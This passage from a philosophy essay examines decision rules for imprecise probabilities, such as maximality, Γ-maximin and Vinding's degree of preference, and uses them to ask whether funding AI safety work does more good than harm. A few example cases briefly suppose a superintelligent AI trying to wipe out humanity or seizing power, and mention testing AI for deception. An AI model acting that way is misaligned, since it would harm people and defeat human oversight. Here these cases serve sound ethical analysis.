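The same point applies to the risk itself. Greaves and MacAskill cite estimates of near-term extinction risk from around 1% to 50%. Under maximality, this wide range does not by itself prevent us from telling whether a programme changes the risk by 1 in 100,000. We compare acting with not acting on one probability function at a time, and the programme can lower a 1% risk and a 50% risk alike. The range would be an obstacle under *interval dominance*, a stricter rule that *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares with maximality. Under interval dominance, one act is better than another only if its lowest expected value is above the other's highest. The programme could never meet this condition, because the ranges with and without it overlap almost completely.

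### Improvements that settle nothing

Suppose the foundation with the wide beliefs finds a better director, who would raise d + S by 0.2 on every probability function. The range becomes −1.8 to 7.2, and the comparison with doing nothing is still unsettled. Philosophers call this *insensitivity to mild sweetening*. It shows that "neither is better" doesn't mean "equally good", because any improvement to one of two equally good options would make it better than the other. Cowen's Principle of Roughness describes the same insensitivity in comparisons of Mozart and Beethoven.

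The improvement of 0.2 units is mild only compared with the range. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, it is worth 200 million lives in expectation. If the foundation ran the programme at all, it would still be right to hire the director, because the improved programme does better than the original on every probability function.

*A Note Against the Maximality Rule* (2026) considers someone who thinks the probability that a pause in AI development would lower existential risk is between 45% and 65%. Under maximality, she may support a pause, oppose it or ignore the subject. The essay objects that this puts her in the same position as someone with exactly even odds. The positions are not quite the same, because a small extra reason would sway the person with even odds but not her. The essay also objects, fairly, that only the extremes of the range affect the verdict. With the wide beliefs, for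 example, replacing 7 with 7,000 would change nothing.

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects to how suddenly the verdict changes. An improvement of 1.9 units would leave the choice unsettled, with a range of −0.1 to 8.9, but an improvement of 2.1 would settle it, with a range of 0.1 to 9.1. He also imagines beings who face torture for life. One option prevents none of the torture, and the expected effect of the other ranges from preventing all of it to adding a nanosecond. Under maximality, neither option is better.

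One commenter defended the rule by denying that any function in a representor counts as an outlier. On this view, each function is one admissible way to represent the evidence, and if they rank the acts differently, the evidence doesn't favor either act. Vinding answered that people who can tell plausible functions from implausible ones can probably also tell which of the plausible ones are more plausible. That seems true of the foundation, which may have kept the function on which S is −3 only because it couldn't quite rule that function out. It would be odd for the decision to depend on that.

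### Judging the programme by other rules

The next table applies some alternative rules to the same programme. Each uses the range of d + S and sets the value of doing nothing at zero. The last row gives Vinding's degree of preference, which is the midpoint of the range divided by half its width, capped at 1 when the whole range is positive.

| Rule | Wide | Wide, improved by 0.2 | Proportional | Reversed |
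|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Either | Either | Fund | Either |
| Compare worst cases | Don't fund | Don't fund | Fund | Don't fund |
| Compare best cases | Fund | Fund | Fund | Fund |
| Degree of preference for funding | 0.56 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.56 |

The cautious verdict in the second row depends on the foundation judging the programme by the worst *difference* it could make. The usual worst-case rule, Γ-maximin, compares the worst *total* outcomes with and without the programme. Suppose the representor has two functions and V is the same on both. On the pessimistic one, the risk of catastrophe is 50% and the programme lowers it by 7 units, to 49.993%. On the optimistic one, the risk is 1% and the programme raises it by 2 units, to 1.002%. The worst total outcome is on the pessimistic function with or without the programme, and the programme improves it. Under Γ-maximin, the foundation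 should therefore fund the programme, even though it might do harm.

Greaves and MacAskill adapt Ellsberg's example to explain why they think a cautious altruist should care about the total. You already stand to win $100 if a ball drawn from an urn with unknown proportions of red and black is red. You may now add a $100 bet on black, either on the same draw or on a draw from another urn that you know is half black. The bet on the unknown urn is more uncertain on its own, but it guarantees you $100 overall. In the same way, a safety programme with very uncertain effects need not make the future more uncertain. This supports the programme only if it works in the most dangerous futures. If the 2 units of harm occurred under the gloomy probability function, Γ-maximin would count against the programme.

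Mogensen finds Γ-maximin far too pessimistic to be a requirement of reason, since the donor would have to act as if the worst estimate were correct. Γ-maximin can also lead people to pay to avoid free information. Vinding uses the following figures to illustrate a different problem with midpoints. Acts A and B have different expected values on four functions, and Z is a background event that will happen whichever act we choose.

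| | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | P₄ | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A with Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A has the higher midpoint without Z, but B has the higher midpoint once Z is included, even though Z adds the same amount to both acts under each probability function. One of the competition's judges thought this a serious defect in a measure of which act has better consequences. Vinding replied that a shift in the background might legitimately matter. If he is wrong, a foundation that compares two grants by their midpoints could wrongly reverse its choice after learning about something that neither grant affects.

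Maximality can let people pass up a sure gain when they make several choices in a row. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on a proposition whose probability we can take to lie between 20% and 80%. One bet pays $15 if the proposition is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees $5, but under maximality a person may refuse each in turn. Elga concluded that there is no plausible decision theory for sets of probability functions. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* tries to answer this objection.

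Elga's example is useful for a funder. Suppose one programme has a net effect of 7 if AI companies heed warnings and −2 if they ignore them, while another has −2 if they heed them and 7 if they ignore them. Neither programme alone is better than nothing on every probability function, but the pair is, because its net effect is 5 either way. A funder who can't settle whether one programme does good might therefore look for a second that does well where the first does badly, although few pairs will match this neatly.

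### What 0.001 lives per $100 rules out

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill took no position on whether people should have imprecise credences, but argued that no plausible amount of imprecision would undermine their conclusion. For example, they said that no reasonable representor contains a probability function on which AI safety work saves only 0.001 lives per $100.

That figure combines the smallest future population with very low estimates of the risk and of the share of that risk $1 billion would remove. Greaves and MacAskill were more hesitant to exclude it from every representor than to reject it as someone's single best estimate.

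The example sets a lower limit on the benefit. But it multiplies three positive inputs, so the result would be positive however pessimistic those inputs were. The critics have in mind probability functions on which the money makes catastrophe more likely, so that the share of risk removed is negative.

With 10¹⁴ future lives, one of the programme's units is worth 100 lives per $100, so the wide range of −2 to 7 becomes −200 to 700 lives. Showing that the benefit can't lie between zero and 0.001 lives, one hundred-thousandth of a unit, therefore excludes almost none of that range. If Greaves and MacAskill mean that no reasonable function gives 0.001 *or less*, they have excluded negative values too, but then they need a reason to think that d + S can't be negative.

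The closest they come to one is the remark that it would be too pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than backfire. This is a fair reply to someone who is sure that safety work does no good, but DiGiovanni needs only one reasonable probability function on which the harm outweighs the good, and he thinks there are many.

Greaves and MacAskill also anticipated the worry about unawareness. They compare us to someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future but had never thought of the benefits of science, and who might have backed the violent spread of Christianity instead. They answer that we can give the catch-all for possibilities we haven't thought of a probability and a value like any other possibility, and they say their figures are reasonable after allowing for this. DiGiovanni objects that we can specify the outcomes we are weighing when we are merely uncertain,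 but not when we are unaware of them, so any value we give the catch-all is arbitrary. The medieval example seems to support him a little, because spreading Christianity by force might have had the higher expected value on every function in that person's representor, and this would have been no evidence that it was good.

No accepted theory settles which probability functions belong in the set. One proposal is to include a function for every chance the evidence leaves open. Mogensen reports a counterexample from the philosopher James Joyce, in which someone draws a coin at random from an urn. For every coin in the urn with some bias towards black, there is another with an equal bias towards grey. The drawn coin's bias could be almost anything, but the right credence that it lands black is exactly one half. So the donor doesn't have to keep a function on which safety work backfires on balance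 just because it might backfire. But the matched pairs justify the single figure in Joyce's case, and the donor knows of nothing comparable about AI companies.

The donor can use the evidence on the pace of AI to decide which probability functions to exclude. On the earlier estimate, acceleration outweighs the benefit only if a dollar of safety spending speeds up AI exceptionally strongly or the work itself is nearly useless. A function that implies this is hard to exclude for a grant to a leading AI company, given what happened after 2017, but easier to exclude for a short analysis that no company would pay for. She could therefore reasonably hold a wide range of probabilities about the first grant and a narrow range about the second.

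### From the extinction button to the grant

*The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), an entry in the August competition, is a short story about where such judgments stop being justified. Passengers on a train must get off before it enters a country where people's beliefs about how to do good are no better founded than the opposite beliefs. At the first station, the choice is whether to press a button that is certain to wipe out humanity. At later stations, it is whether to stop a superintelligent AI, then a group of bioengineers, then the leaders of the nuclear states from trying to wipe out humanity. Lobbying the US government about nuclear risk is much further along, and general community building for AI safety is last on the list.

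The choices get harder partly because of what the story calls the Smokey Bear effect. Putting out small fires can leave a forest with more fuel for a large one, and preventing an attack that humanity would have survived might likewise keep it from learning from that attack. This hardly matters when the attacker is a superintelligent AI that would probably succeed, but it matters more when the attack would probably fail. By the time the story reaches the lobbying station, there are also other worries, such as how Russia would respond.

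The essay distinguishes *unconditional cluelessness*, the view that nobody could ever be justified in thinking one act has better total consequences than another, from *expansive cluelessness*, the view that this is true of nearly all the choices people now face. According to the essay, DiGiovanni holds only the expansive view, and the extinction button refutes the unconditional one. A commenter objected that the button is a clear case only because its description includes the outcome. If the button just had a label reading "guaranteed catastrophe", we would have to ask whether the label was true. The stop button for the AI is a better example, since the attack might fail even if nobody pressed the button, and most people would still press it.

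That shows some uncertainty about consequences is tolerable, but not how much. The story's most experienced traveller gets off well before any realistic choice and admits that her exact stop is a bit arbitrary. DiGiovanni's test, given in reply to Ngo, is whether the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about the details. We can apply it to the programme. With the narrow beliefs, the worst side effect would have to double, from −0.5 to −1, before the verdict changed. With the wide beliefs, it would have to shrink by two-thirds, from −3 to −1. With the proportional beliefs, companies would have to use up all of the safety gain instead of half.

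A funder can compare these margins with the reasons for her figures. The narrow beliefs are too fragile to rely on if those reasons would have supported −1 as well as they supported −0.5, but not if she would have needed new evidence to write −1. This still takes judgment, but she can consider one side effect at a time and doesn't have to assess the whole future.

A similar series of cases for AI safety might start with switching off a system that is already trying to seize power. The second case might be funding a deception test whose results a company has promised to abide by, the third funding a test whose results the company may ignore, and the fourth general field-building. The donor's grant is an example of the third case. She could turn it into the second by getting the company's promise before she pays.
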